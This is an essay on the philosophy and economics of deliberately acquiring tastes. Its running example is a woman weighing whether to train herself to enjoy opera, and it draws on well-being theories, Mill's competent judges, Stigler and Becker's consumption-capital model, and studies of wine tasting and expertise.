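# Improving One's Own Tastes: Prudential Reasons to Change What One Wants, and Systems That Shape Preferences

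## What counts as a taste, and what would it mean to improve one?

What people like changes over their lives, and sometimes they change it on purpose, by training themselves to enjoy black coffee, long-distance running, silent films, or the company of strangers. Some philosophers who study well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, ask whether a person can have a self-interested reason to change her likings in this way, and by whose standards the new ones would count as better. Changing preferences also raise a problem for economists and decision theorists, whose models of choice usually start from a fixed set of preferences.

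In *A reader writes*, the critic Teachout (2003) reports that a 24-year-old friend asked him, "Why would I want to learn to like something that tastes bad?" They were talking about sushi, but soon moved on to opera. The friend had heard three operas (*Macbeth*, *The Rake's Progress* and *Orfeo ed Euridice*) and felt certain that opera was not for her. Suppose the friend, whom we can call Clara, starts to waver. A colleague offers to take her to the opera for a season, lend her recordings and explain what to listen for. Clara expects a dull winter, but also a fair chance of loving opera by the end of it. Would accepting the offer be worth it, for her own sake?

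Clara's boredom is a matter of taste. A *taste* is a lasting disposition to enjoy or be drawn to things of some kind for their own sake. "Lasting" rules out a passing craving, and "for their own sake" rules out the subscriber who goes to the opera to be seen. Tastes are a kind of pro-attitude, which Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes as a way of being positively oriented towards something, such as feeling moved to bring it about, being glad when it happens, thinking of it with pleasure or seeing it in a good light. Plans and commitments can be pro-attitudes too. An *evaluative outlook* is the whole set of tastes, attitudes and values from which a person judges what is worth having. Clara's includes a love of dancing, a conviction that evenings are for company and a mild contempt for any entertainment that needs programme notes. A season at the opera, though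 meant to change only one taste, might disturb other parts of this outlook.

An *affective capacity* is an ability to feel certain responses, such as delight in counterpoint, that a person needs in order to enjoy some goods. In *A Taste for Habits*, Arielli (2024) distinguishes learning a motor skill, such as driving, from learning an "appreciative" one. One of Arielli's examples suggests why argument alone will not be enough for Clara. A good case for atonal music may convince a listener of its value without helping her enjoy it. To enjoy it, she needs repetition, familiarity and a new way of listening. What a person judges to be good and what she likes can differ for years. Arielli quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we may prefer bridge to poetry and still think it better to prefer poetry. A preference about which preferences to have is a *meta-preference*.

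*Prudence* is the standpoint from which we assess choices only by how they affect the chooser's own good, and a *prudential reason* counts for or against an act because of the agent's own well-being. Clara may have other reasons to go, such as pleasing her colleague or keeping the local company solvent, but these do not count from the standpoint of prudence. The question whether opera lovers have *good* taste in the critic's sense does not count at the outset either, because a finer ear could leave Clara worse off if all it did was spoil the musicals she used to sing along to. People do care about that question, however. Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, who put it to participants from a representative American sample, start from the observation that most people separate good taste from bad even though most also seem to treat aesthetic judgement as subjective.

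### Three changes that look alike

Suppose by the second spring Clara goes to the opera every month and looks forward to it. We can't tell from her attendance alone what has changed.

Clara may only have learned that going to the opera brings in work, because her firm's best clients hold season tickets. She then has a new *instrumental* preference: she wants opera as a means to something she wanted all along. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, propose testing for this by imagining a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If Clara would press it to win the client and stay at home, her taste has not changed. Similarly, someone who likes coffee for its taste should be happy drinking good decaf with nobody watching. Clara may also keep going out of habit, without liking the music any better, because after enough visits she knows where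 to park and when the bar is quiet, so going takes less effort.

Or Clara may have discovered a taste she already had. Her first three operas were not mainstream choices, as Teachout grants, and perhaps she hears *La bohème*, loves it from the first act, and would have loved it five years earlier too. People can be badly wrong about what they like, which Melchionne, in *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, calls aesthetic unreliability. Experience does not always correct the mistake. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, model people who must try things to learn whether they like them, and find that some tastes are never discovered, because trying one thing means giving up another. So whatever one thinks of changing tastes, Clara has a prudential reason to sample a little more widely, since she may learn more about the tastes she already has.

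In the remaining case, *La bohème* bores her as well, and so do the next four. She keeps going out of stubbornness or loyalty to her colleague, and some time in the second winter she notices that she wants to hear the quartet again. This is an acquired taste, which Arielli (2018), in *Acquired Taste*, defines as a liking that grows slowly, through learning, experience or effort, for something people usually do not appreciate at first. Clara has gained a new *final* preference, because she now wants for its own sake something she did not want before, and nothing she learned along the way shows that opera served her earlier wants. Chapman and Gneezy divide the process into two phases. In the first, something other than liking keeps the person at the activity, and in the second, the new preference does. They cite a Talmudic counsel to study and do good deeds even for a reward, since that leads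 to doing them for their own sake.

The line between discovering a taste and acquiring one is not sharp. Chapman and Gneezy describe the novice skier, frightened until she can stay upright, as building skills that uncover a preference she already had. Almost every acquired taste could be called hidden in this way if we add the words "given enough training", including Clara's, since she was always going to love opera once she had the ear for it. It seems better to ask what the training changed. Clara made a discovery if it gave her access to an experience of a kind she already liked, and she acquired a taste if it changed what she likes. Real cases probably mix the two, and only the acquired part raises the full puzzle about improvement.

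Some theorists would deny that there is any such part. On their view all preference change is really belief change: basic wants stay put, and people learn more about how to meet them. Clara always wanted absorption and intensity, and has found out that opera supplies them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend a close relative of this view. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their target is the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen the taste for it. In their model nobody wants hours of music as such. A person wants music *appreciation*, M, and produces it from time, t, and a stock of skill, S:

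M = M(t, S)

U = U(M, Z)

Here Z stands for everything else Clara consumes, and U for her utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much she prefers them. Past listening adds to S, which Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital", so an hour at the opera yields more appreciation than it did last year. Because the same appreciation now takes less time, she seeks more of it, though the function U never changes. This version explains the change in her behavior by her greater skill and the time it saves, while the simpler version explains it by her beliefs. In both versions, learning to love opera is an investment, and her fixed preferences determine whether it is worthwhile.

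Stigler and Becker concede that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and they rest their case on how much behaviour it explains. That may be enough for predicting ticket sales, but it makes for a strained description of Clara. If they are right, she wanted music appreciation even on the evenings when the music bored her, and the only evidence for that desire is that she later came to enjoy the music. Information can also change what people enjoy without showing them a better way to get what they want. News of a death can end someone's pleasure in parties, although parties are still as good for meeting people as they were before. If even a few tastes change in this deeper way, we need to explain what would make such a change an improvement.

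### What each theory would count as an improvement

Any answer depends on what well-being is. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three families, which philosophers still use.

*Hedonism* is the theory that well-being consists in pleasures minus pains. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defines pleasures as experiences that a person finds attractive solely because of their experiential quality, so only how a life feels from the inside matters. For a hedonist, Clara's taste improves if the life with opera in it has a better balance of pleasure over pain, after subtracting the dull winter and any joy in dancing that she loses, whether or not the music is good. Parfit argues that quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem are pleasures because the person wants each experience while having it, not because they share a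 distinctive feeling. He repeats a story about Freud, who refused painkillers near death because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to muddled euphoria. On the view that Parfit calls preference-hedonism, the torment was the better state for Freud. A preference-hedonist would judge Clara's evenings by what she wants during them, but the season would change those wants.

*Desire satisfactionism* is the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) explains that stronger desires count for more, and that a desire is satisfied if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, few people defend a version of the theory that counts every preference. Most defenders count only desires for things for their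 own sake, and many count only the desires a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts.

Improvement is hard to define on this theory. If Clara now gets all the dancing she wants, and would later get all the opera she wanted, the two lives differ only in the number and strength of her desires. Counting those can give odd results. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the addict each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always available. If we add up the satisfied desires, becoming an addict was a change for the better. Appealing to informed desires raises a different problem, which Heathwood illustrates with a remark by the philosopher James Griffin: giving Griffin caviar now would do him no favour, unless it was part of training his palate. He might want the caviar if he were fully informed, but as he is, he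 would get nothing out of it.

*Objective-list* theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly. On this approach, a taste improves when it draws the person towards the good things on the list. A taste for opera seems a strong candidate, but that depends on what the list includes. Hooker defends a list of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, which leaves out the appreciation of beauty. Hooker argues that if beauty is subjective, like the deliciousness of pears, a person who finds more of it gains only the pleasure or friendship that it brings. If beauty is objective, appreciating it may count as a kind of important knowledge.

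Parfit closes with a composite theory, on which what is good for a person is engaging in worthwhile things while strongly wanting to. Either the engagement or the desire alone has little or no value. Clara, bored at a great performance, would then get almost nothing from it, and a change of taste could supply the desire she lacks. Hooker disagrees that both are needed, because a relationship that someone resented for years may have benefited her all along.

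### The puzzle

On all these theories, except in their purest versions, a person's own attitudes help determine what is good for her. There is good reason for this, since, as Heathwood says, following Peter Railton, it is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things that leave her utterly unimpressed and always will. But Clara is proposing to change her attitudes. By her present tastes, the season would take up scarce evenings with something she does not care for and may leave her caring less for what she loves now, but by the tastes she would have afterwards, it would be the best thing she ever did. Which judgment she ends up holding depends on the very choice she is trying to assess.

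In a starker example from Bykvist, a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In a companion case, someone knows that whether they marry or stay single, they will come to prefer the other state. Marriage would give them perfectionist ideals that the marriage fails to meet, while staying single would give them laxer ideals that make marriage look attractive. For Bykvist, the difficulty is to find a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it change with the choice.

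One of two options isn't necessarily better for someone just because she chose it knowing what both would be like and never regretted it. Parfit considers an evening when someone could go to a party or stay home with *King Lear*. If she would have been glad of either choice, this test implies that each option was better than the other, which is impossible.

An objective list supplies a standard independent of Clara's preferences, but only where it ranks the options. Bykvist points out that theorists who combine objective worth with personal endorsement may need preferences to break ties between equally worthy things, and then they have to say which preferences count. Many choices between tastes are plausibly ties of this kind. A list that ranked opera above jazz, for example, would be strange. A hedonist who treats pleasure as a plain feeling also has a standard independent of Clara's preferences,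 but must deny that anything else she cares about bears on her good.

If a person's attitudes help determine what is good for her, and a change in taste replaces those attitudes, it is unclear by what standard the change is an improvement. If we judge by the attitudes she ends up with, a pill that made her want exactly what she already has would count as a benefit. So might an adaptive preference, which a person forms because the alternatives were, or seemed, out of reach. If we judge by the attitudes she starts with, she would have a prudential reason to acquire a taste only if it served something she already wanted.

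## Why might a person have self-interested reason to cultivate a new taste?

Clara's colleague can make a good case for the season at the opera even before anyone settles whose attitudes should set the standard. The case runs roughly like this:

1. Some goods benefit a person only if she can respond to them, for example by enjoying them or caring about them.
2. People can train themselves to respond to things that now leave them cold.
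3. The goods that this training opens up can be worth more to a person than the training costs her.
4. So, when they are worth more, she has a prudential reason to train.

The argument requires only that Clara have room in her life for another source of benefit, not that opera be better than dancing. It also does not establish how strong her reason is, since learning Portuguese or getting more sleep might do her more good than cultivating a taste for opera.

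### Who can accept the argument

Hedonists accept step 1 in its strongest form, since on their theory a superb performance that bores Clara does her no good. Desire satisfactionists accept a version that replaces enjoying with wanting, as Griffin's caviar example illustrates. Parfit's composite theory includes step 1. Objective-list theorists have less reason to accept it, as Hooker's case of the resented friendship shows. But even Hooker's list includes pleasure, and people get no pleasure from music that bores them.

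*Prudential Perfectionism* defines the good for an x as flourishing as an x, which is why a cat's good differs from its owner's. If flourishing as a human being includes having a wide range of feeling, Clara benefits from acquiring the ear for opera, and not only from the evenings she later spends using it. The philosopher Besser argues that an activity can have perfectionist value because it develops a person's capacities, whether or not she enjoys it, and that being absorbed in something has a value of its own. Either idea would make the training less of a sacrifice, since a winter Clara doesn't enjoy might still do her some good. The value of absorption gives her less reason to begin, though, because a bored listener is not absorbed.

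The theories differ more on step 3, where a person compares the benefits with the drawbacks. Hedonists can do this easily by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains, no matter when they occur, though they may disagree about what goes into the sum. Fanciullo (2020) describes an "objective hedonism" on which the worth of the things a person enjoys affects how much the enjoyment adds to her well-being. An objective hedonist could count an evening of great opera for more than an equally pleasant evening of something trivial.

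Desire satisfactionists find step 3 harder, because the opera evenings would satisfy desires that Clara will have only if she trains. If only her present desires count, those evenings seem to be worth nothing to her. But people also have meta-preferences. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, distinguishes a person's *limited preferences*, which rank situations while her tastes stay fixed, from her *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of situations and tastes. Two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent might have the same limited preferences about food but different extended preferences, because only one of them would trade his taste for fine dining for a taste for music if he could be sure of enough music to enjoy.

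The gourmand who would swap already has a preference that training his ear would serve. So a theorist who counts only present desires can accept step 3 for him, and for Clara too if she would like to be an opera lover, but has to reject it for the contented gourmand. A theorist who also counts the desires that training would create can accept step 3 for all of them, but then needs a way to avoid recommending Parfit's addictive drug too.

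### How the training works

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and all the theories can accept it to the extent that it is true. Tastes clearly change with exposure, but it is less clear how far a person can steer them. Nobody can acquire a taste just by deciding to, and Arielli argues that if a decision were enough, the person must in some form have had the liking already. People can, however, try to develop a taste indirectly. Clara can play the same recording many times, act as if she enjoyed it, spend time with people who do, look for similarities between an aria and a song she loves, and dwell on the parts that please her. Arielli stresses that these methods can fail or lead to a result she had not planned.

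McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, gives an account of desire that would explain why such methods sometimes succeed where argument does not. On this account, having a desire is a bit like seeing: a thing appears good to us through an affective capacity to pick out what is valuable in it. That capacity works on whatever we already notice and believe about the thing. McCormack compares this to looking at trees. Giulia walks through a eucalypt forest and sees two species, one with round leaves and one with long ones. Once Valentina explains that the saplings of this species have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones, Giulia sees one species.

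Clara might have a similar experience if someone tells her that each of the four singers in a quartet is hiding something from the other three. She would hear more in it and so have more to like. But knowing more about something can fail to change whether we want it. McCormack's coffee drinker has just brushed her teeth, knows that coffee will taste repulsive with mint, and may want it anyway. Similarly, Clara could learn everything in the programme notes and still be bored. If the training does work, it may continue through something like the process that Besser attributes to the philosopher Matthen, in which pleasure reinforces a way of engaging with the work until the person needs no other motive.

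### Mill's competent judges

Clara cannot yet tell how much she would get out of the evenings that training would open to her. Her colleague, who has had the training, has some idea. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, proposes that we trust people in the colleague's position. He holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, he considers it so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. If these judges disagree, he defers to the majority.

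Mill points out that only people who have felt both of two pleasures can tell us which is more intense, so relying on the same people to tell us which is better need not be snobbish. Even a hedonist who ignores differences in quality, and only wants to know how much Clara would enjoy the opera, has to ask someone who knows it.

Hauskeller and Schaupp object that most people would not give up sex for any amount of opera, or chocolate for any amount of reading. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill never said they should. Mill says what would follow *if* judges who know both pleasures refused every trade, which leaves room for cases where quality and quantity both count. A wine drinker may choose 125 ml of a better wine over 250 ml of a worse one without preferring a drop of it to a cellar of the worse one. Saunders also argues that a pleasure can be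 "higher" only relative to another pleasure, and that the same activity can supply several pleasures. One person drinks sparkling wine for the bubbles and the light head, while another drinks it slowly for the bouquet.

Schaupp's better objection is that someone who refuses to give up reading for any amount of chocolate may just want some of each. Saunders replies that the test should compare one pleasure with another, not both with one alone, but grants that Mill shifts from comparing pleasures to comparing whole ways of life. This shift matters little for Clara, because if she took up opera without giving up dancing, the added variety would be part of what she gained.

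The more worrying problem is that the judges' training may have biased them. The philosopher George Santayana, quoted in The Marginalian (2021), says that people get half their standards from their first masters and half from their first loves, and that these standards harden into prejudices by which they judge all other beauty. If Santayana is right, an opera lover's low opinion of musicals may come mostly from their teachers rather than from the musicals themselves.

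Mill says that some people who once loved poetry come to prefer drink or idleness because they have lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which is "a very tender plant" and dies without care. Their choice does not count because they can no longer enjoy both pleasures. By the same reasoning, an opera lover who has lost the ability to enjoy musicals through neglect is no judge of musicals. Mill's judges must be "equally susceptible to both classes of pleasures", so if learning to love opera tends to kill the older pleasure, few opera lovers will qualify. There is also a selection problem, since people who endured a dull winter and then gave up never acquired an ear for opera and are therefore excluded as judges.

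I think this weakens the test but doesn't defeat it, as long as we follow Saunders's reading of Mill, on which the judges' preference is evidence that one pleasure is better, not what makes it better. We can discount biased evidence. The most useful judge for Clara would be someone who came to opera late and still enjoys going to musicals. But even that person can only tell her what opera is like for those who come to love it, not how likely she is to become one of them.

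Clara's present tastes are not neutral either. *Demand*, a survey of the economics of the arts by Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, describes a person who starts out with more taste for classical music than for popular music but hears only popular music. Her liking for popular music grows with experience while her liking for classical music stays the same, and she ends up preferring popular music. Clara first loved dance tunes, and her boredom at three operas is weak evidence about what she would enjoy after hearing thirty.

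### Appreciation as capital

Stigler and Becker have no need of judges, because in their model Clara's tastes stay fixed and only her skill grows. They give a rule for how it grows:

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Here S_j is her stock of musical skill in period j, the Ms are the amounts of appreciation she produced in earlier periods, and E_j is her education and other relevant human capital. Stigler and Becker call a good *beneficially addictive* if past appreciation raises the stock and *harmfully addictive* if it lowers it. Their example of a harmfully addictive good is heroin. Each episode of euphoria makes the next harder to produce, so a user may take increasing amounts of the drug while getting less out of it.

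The model gives a price for appreciation, which they call a shadow price because Clara pays it in time and not at a box office:

π_j = w/MP_j − A_j

The wage w is what an hour of her time is worth, MP_j is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields, and A_j is the value of the time she will save later because today's listening made her a better listener. One of her first evenings at the opera therefore costs less than it seems to, since part of what she spends is an investment. A_j shrinks towards zero as she nears the end of her life and has fewer years left to benefit. Stigler and Becker explain in the same way why the old change their habits less than the young when the world around them changes. The old have less time to recoup the investment, so they would change less even if they were no more set in their ways.

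Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette give a simpler version:

X_t = s_t x_t

s_t = s_{t−1} + r x_{t−1}

Appreciation is the number of outings multiplied by a stock, and every outing adds a fixed amount to the stock. Suppose Clara's stock starts at 1, each outing adds 0.02, and she goes out 50 times a year. She gets 50 units of appreciation in the first year, 100 in the second and 150 in the third, from the same number of outings.

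They compare this with a rival model of their own, "learning by consuming", in which a person's taste is fixed but unknown to her. Each outing brings a surprise, pleasant or unpleasant, and the surprises average out at zero:

s_t = E_{t−1}(s_t) + ε_t

The first term on the right is the taste she expected to find, and ε_t is the surprise. The two models have opposite implications for what Clara should do after a dull evening. If she is accumulating capital, the evening will help her enjoy opera more later, and she should keep going. If she is discovering a fixed taste, a run of evenings duller than she expected is evidence that she doesn't much like opera, and she should consider stopping. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette suggest that both processes may be at work at successive stages of consumption. That seems right to me, but it means that Clara often won't know whether a dull evening is building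 her taste for opera or showing that she doesn't have one.

An article in Mises Daily criticizes Stigler and Becker for defining changes in taste out of existence by renaming them changes in capital. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because an outing yields just as much whether we call the stock a taste or a skill. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, for example, call the stock s the individual's taste for art. The distinction matters when we ask whether Clara is better off, since only a skill would leave her with fixed preferences by which to judge the investment.

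The model also slightly understates how unpleasant training can be. Stigler and Becker assume that an extra hour always yields some extra appreciation, so all Clara loses by spending a dull evening is the chance to do something else with it. But boredom can also be unpleasant in itself.

### Patience, gratitude and friendship

The training is easy to see in the case of opera, but the argument applies just as well to attitudes and feelings. In *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, Dabbs (2021) extends the Stigler–Becker model to virtue, treating it as a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. The idea that people acquire such things by practice is much older. Arielli quotes Aristotle's remark that we become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones.

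Patience lets a person enjoy things that come slowly, such as a garden or a child's first attempts to read aloud. An impatient parent can sit through the reading and miss most of what is enjoyable about it. Similarly, someone who lacks gratitude and takes every favour as her due still gets a lift to the airport, but misses the pleasure of noticing that somebody wanted to help her.

Openness to friendship may be the most important case. A man might assume that anyone who is nice to him wants something. People invite him to things, but he never tells them anything that matters, so he never experiences being known and liked anyway. If he could learn to trust people a little sooner, he would benefit more from their company. A hedonist would say so because the man would enjoy it more, and an objective-list theorist because he would have real friends. Maintaining this openness would remain part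 of friendship after he had made friends, since, as Voorhoeve points out, deep friendship includes being prepared to take steps to maintain one's affection for the friend.

Unlike a taste for opera, attitudes such as patience, gratitude and trust can be exercised almost anywhere for free. They also carry risks. A patient employee may stay too long in a bad job, and a grateful one may mistake ordinary decency for kindness. Someone who learns to trust people will sometimes trust the wrong ones. Mill says that a being with higher faculties is open to suffering "at more points", and the same is true of someone with warmer feelings.

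### Fifty evenings a year

How often do the benefits of a new taste outweigh the losses from acquiring it? Suppose Clara will go out 50 evenings a year for another 20 years and, as things are, gets 1 unit of benefit from each evening, for a total of 1,000. The units can represent pleasure or whatever else the right theory counts as a benefit. Now suppose she spends the first year's evenings at demanding concerts, including operas, and loses 1 unit each evening. If the training works, she gets 3 units from every fine concert after that.

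| What happens | First year | Each later year | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara does not train | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Training works, and every evening is a fine concert | −50 | 150 | 2,800 |
| Training fails, and she goes back to her old evenings | −50 | 50 | 900 |
| Training works, but there are only 10 fine concerts a year | −50 | 70 | 1,280 |
| Training works, there are only 10 fine concerts a year, and other evenings fall to 0.25 | −50 | 40 | 710 |

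If every evening could be a fine concert, Clara would be gambling 100 units to win 1,800. With a chance of success p, training beats staying as she is when

2,800p + 900(1 − p) > 1,000

which works out at p > 1/19, or about 5%. She could think that she will almost certainly fail and still have good reason to try. With n years ahead of her the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so with only five years left she would need a 25% chance, which fits Stigler and Becker's point about age. The sum treats a unit in year 20 as equal to a unit in year 2. Stigler and Becker think that a consistent belief in stable preferences requires this too, but a more impatient Clara would want better odds.

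The numbers depend heavily on two things the colleague may forget to mention: how many fine concerts there are and what the training does to old pleasures. If her town has only 10 fine concerts a year and her old evenings stay as good as ever, she still gains from successful training, but much less, and the gamble is worth taking only if her chance of success is over 26%. But suppose a trained ear makes her wince at the dance band's tuning and find musicals thin, so that an ordinary evening is worth only a quarter of what it was. Her total then falls to 710, which leaves her worse off than if the training had failed. In that case the gamble isn't worth taking at any chance of success, and it gets worse as that chance rises.

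With 10 fine concerts a year, Clara breaks even if her other evenings keep about 63% of their old value. If their value does fall to 0.25, she needs at least 16 fine concerts a year. So the recordings her colleague offered to lend may matter more than the season ticket, if she can learn to enjoy them at home nearly as much as live concerts.

Experiments on expertise could partly answer whether training spoils older pleasures. The survey evidence that Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette collect is mixed. One study found that people who like one kind of classical music tend to like other kinds, but tend not to like popular music. In an Italian survey, however, people who took an active part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Neither result shows how much anyone enjoyed what they heard, or whether training caused the difference.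 Still, the Italian result suggests that musical training need not narrow a person's tastes. Saunders's two wine drinkers could be the same person on different nights, and training seems much safer when it adds a new way of enjoying things without removing the old one.

### Expensive tastes, and cheap ones

In the worst row of the table, Clara has acquired what philosophers call an *expensive taste*. Otterholt, in *The Taste Approach*, takes the definition from G. A. Cohen: a person's tastes are expensive if it costs more to provide her than to provide others with a given level of satisfaction. Political philosophers have mostly asked whether a just society should compensate people for having such tastes. Otterholt asks whether it might be better to change the tastes, and puts the idea in a formula:

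W = I/C

A person's well-being depends on both their income and the cost of satisfying their tastes. For simplicity, income here stands in for every other resource. Governments and individuals usually try to raise well-being by raising income, but they could also lower the cost of tastes.

If we count Clara's 50 evenings a year as her income, C is 1 before she trains. C falls to a third if training works and fine concerts are plentiful, but rises to 1.25 if they are scarce and her other evenings are spoiled. So a refined taste is not always an expensive one, and a sensible person would check which concerts are available nearby before cultivating a taste for them.

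Otterholt also describes the opposite policy, deliberately cultivating inexpensive preferences. In one example, Dave wants gold and is neutral about silver, but his preferences later reverse. Silver costs less, so he gets more of what he wants on the same income, and Otterholt concludes that he is better off. Otterholt has government policy in mind, but Dave could follow the same advice himself.

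The conclusion needs an assumption that Otterholt's demand curves don't supply. Suppose Dave has 100 to spend, gold costs 50 an ounce, and silver costs 5. If his taste changes from gold to silver, he can buy 20 ounces of silver instead of 2 ounces of gold, but he is better off only if he cares enough about each ounce of silver. If he longed for gold and is only mildly pleased by silver, the change may have left him worse off. Clara's table avoids this problem only because, by stipulation, it uses the same scale for her evenings before and after training.

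Making one's tastes easier to satisfy also has no natural stopping point. Otterholt tells of a horseman mourning his best horse, which died after he had taught it not to eat and just as it was learning not to drink. A person who kept making her tastes easier to satisfy could end up wanting only what she already has, or very little at all, and it is a further question whether that would be as good as getting what she wanted before. Voorhoeve raises a different worry about people who rank their possible preferences only by how easy they are to satisfy. Such people could not be committed to a cause or a friend, because commitment includes wanting to go on caring when it becomes difficult. The man who learned to trust people would have to be ready to unlearn it as soon as one of his friends became ill and needed care.

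Otterholt's remedy is to cultivate cheap preferences only when other plausible theories of well-being also count them as good for us. Otterholt gives preferences for productive and healthy activities as examples. A taste for long walks passes this test easily, since walking costs next to nothing, gives pleasure and keeps people fit. Clara's dancing also does well on it, so she has a reason to make sure that whatever she learns at the opera does not spoil her dancing.

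## Do trained tastes bring more enjoyment?

Clara's table used invented numbers for how much training increases enjoyment of fine concerts and reduces enjoyment of ordinary evenings. Ideally, researchers would test these numbers by training a random half of a large group for a year and then tracking everyone's enjoyment for a decade. The nearest evidence comes from wine drinkers, film critics and students looking at paintings.

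### Trained and untrained wine drinkers

Wine suits the question because people take courses in it and bottles vary enormously in price. The tasting has to be blind because people enjoy the same wine more when they think it cost more. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings, at which 506 volunteers drank 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Tasters and pourers knew only each wine's colour. Tasters rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", scored from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

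Untrained drinkers liked dearer wines slightly less than cheap ones, while trained drinkers seemed to like them slightly more. The difference between the two groups is fairly secure, but the upward trend among trained drinkers is not. If there were no such trend, an estimate that far from zero would still turn up by chance almost one time in ten. The fitted lines are:

Untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 ln(price)

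Trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 ln(price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so going from $1 to $10 has the same effect as going from $10 to $100. The lines give these predictions:

| | $10 bottle | $100 bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained drinker | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Trained drinker | 2.10 | 2.30 |

This looks like a mild version of the worst row in Clara's table. The trained drinker enjoys the fine bottle slightly more and the ordinary one slightly less. Someone who took the course and switched from $10 wine to $100 wine would gain less than a tenth of a point. If she still drank the $10 wine on some evenings, she would need the $100 wine on about 32 evenings out of 50 to match the average rating that an untrained drinker gives the $10 wine.

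That last figure is uncertain, because trained drinkers may rate more strictly. A sommelier's "Okay" could describe the same pleasure as a beginner's "Good". When Goldstein and colleagues allowed each taster a personal baseline, the two groups still responded differently to price, but we cannot tell from this adjustment whether a low baseline means less pleasure or higher standards. The sample also included few expensive wines. Without its cheapest and most expensive tenths, prices run only from $6 to $15. The two groups' ratings match at $25.70 in the full sample, but at about $12 under the equations for the reduced sample, which would mean that trained drinkers match beginners' ratings at a much lower price.

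Price and training together explain only about half a percent of the variation in ratings, so a drinker's enjoyment depends mostly on other things. The drinkers also chose whether to train, and Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the trained drinkers acquired their taste or had an innate ability that drew them to wine courses. If the ability was innate, a course might do little for someone like Clara.

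### Do experts feel less?

A trained drinker might also rate a wine highly but feel less while drinking it. Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021) found in *Emotionally Numb* that people who develop expertise in something they consume for pleasure tend to respond to it with less intense emotion. They drew on 6 million observations of more than 700,000 consumers.

The researchers measured emotion with software that scores words from 0 to 9 for emotional charge. "Loved" scores 8.26 and "enjoyable" 6.58, according to Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021), an account from the business school where two of the researchers work. Over 13 years on the film site Rotten Tomatoes, professional critics' reviews scored 0.126 lower than ordinary viewers' reviews, after adjusting for how positive the reviews were. That is about a thirteenth of the difference between "enjoyable" and "loved".

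Professional critics may write less emotionally than they feel, so the researchers also followed individual users of two sites for wine and beer notes. Each user's language became less emotional as they reviewed more drinks, which rules out the explanation that unemotional people become experts. But the users may have become bored, since a five-hundredth wine may be less exciting than a fifth whether or not the drinker has learned anything. They may also have picked up less emotional vocabulary from one another.

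An online experiment with 601 people came closer to isolating the effect of learning. Everyone chose adjectives for six photographs, took a short course on either photography or wine tasting, and then chose adjectives for six more photographs. The emotionality of their adjectives fell by roughly 0.1 among people who took the photography course and said they had then judged the pictures as an expert might. It stayed about the same among people who took the wine course and those who took the photography course but said they hadn't applied it. Kellogg Insight concludes that using expertise, not merely having it, causes the numbness. That is plausible, but the researchers assigned only the courses at random. People chose whether to apply what they had learned, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

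If using expertise is the problem, people should be able to recover by setting it aside. In a further experiment, 196 people described ten photographs and rated their own expertise. With little guidance, the more expert participants chose less emotional words than the novices. The gap disappeared when participants were told to concentrate on the feelings the pictures evoked. Perhaps the experts really did feel more, or perhaps anyone told to concentrate on feelings will choose emotional words. If the first explanation is right, Clara could learn what to listen for in a quartet and still set that knowledge aside on some nights.

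The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Does expertise make consumers emotionally numb?* (2021) reprints in part, calls the numbness a "hedonic cost", which goes a little beyond the data. The wine and beer notes became less emotional whether or not the user liked the drink, so experts may feel less displeasure at bad drinks as well as less delight in good ones. A calm pleasure also need not be a small one. Someone who calls a performance "perfect" has used a less emotional word than "loved", but may want the experience to continue just as much, and on Parfit's preference-hedonism the size of a pleasure depends on how much it is wanted.

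### Does liking track quality or familiarity?

Much of Clara's training would consist of hearing the same music again. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. It can occur even when people don't remember the encounters. If this effect alone explains why opera lovers love opera, their devotion is weak evidence that opera is good.

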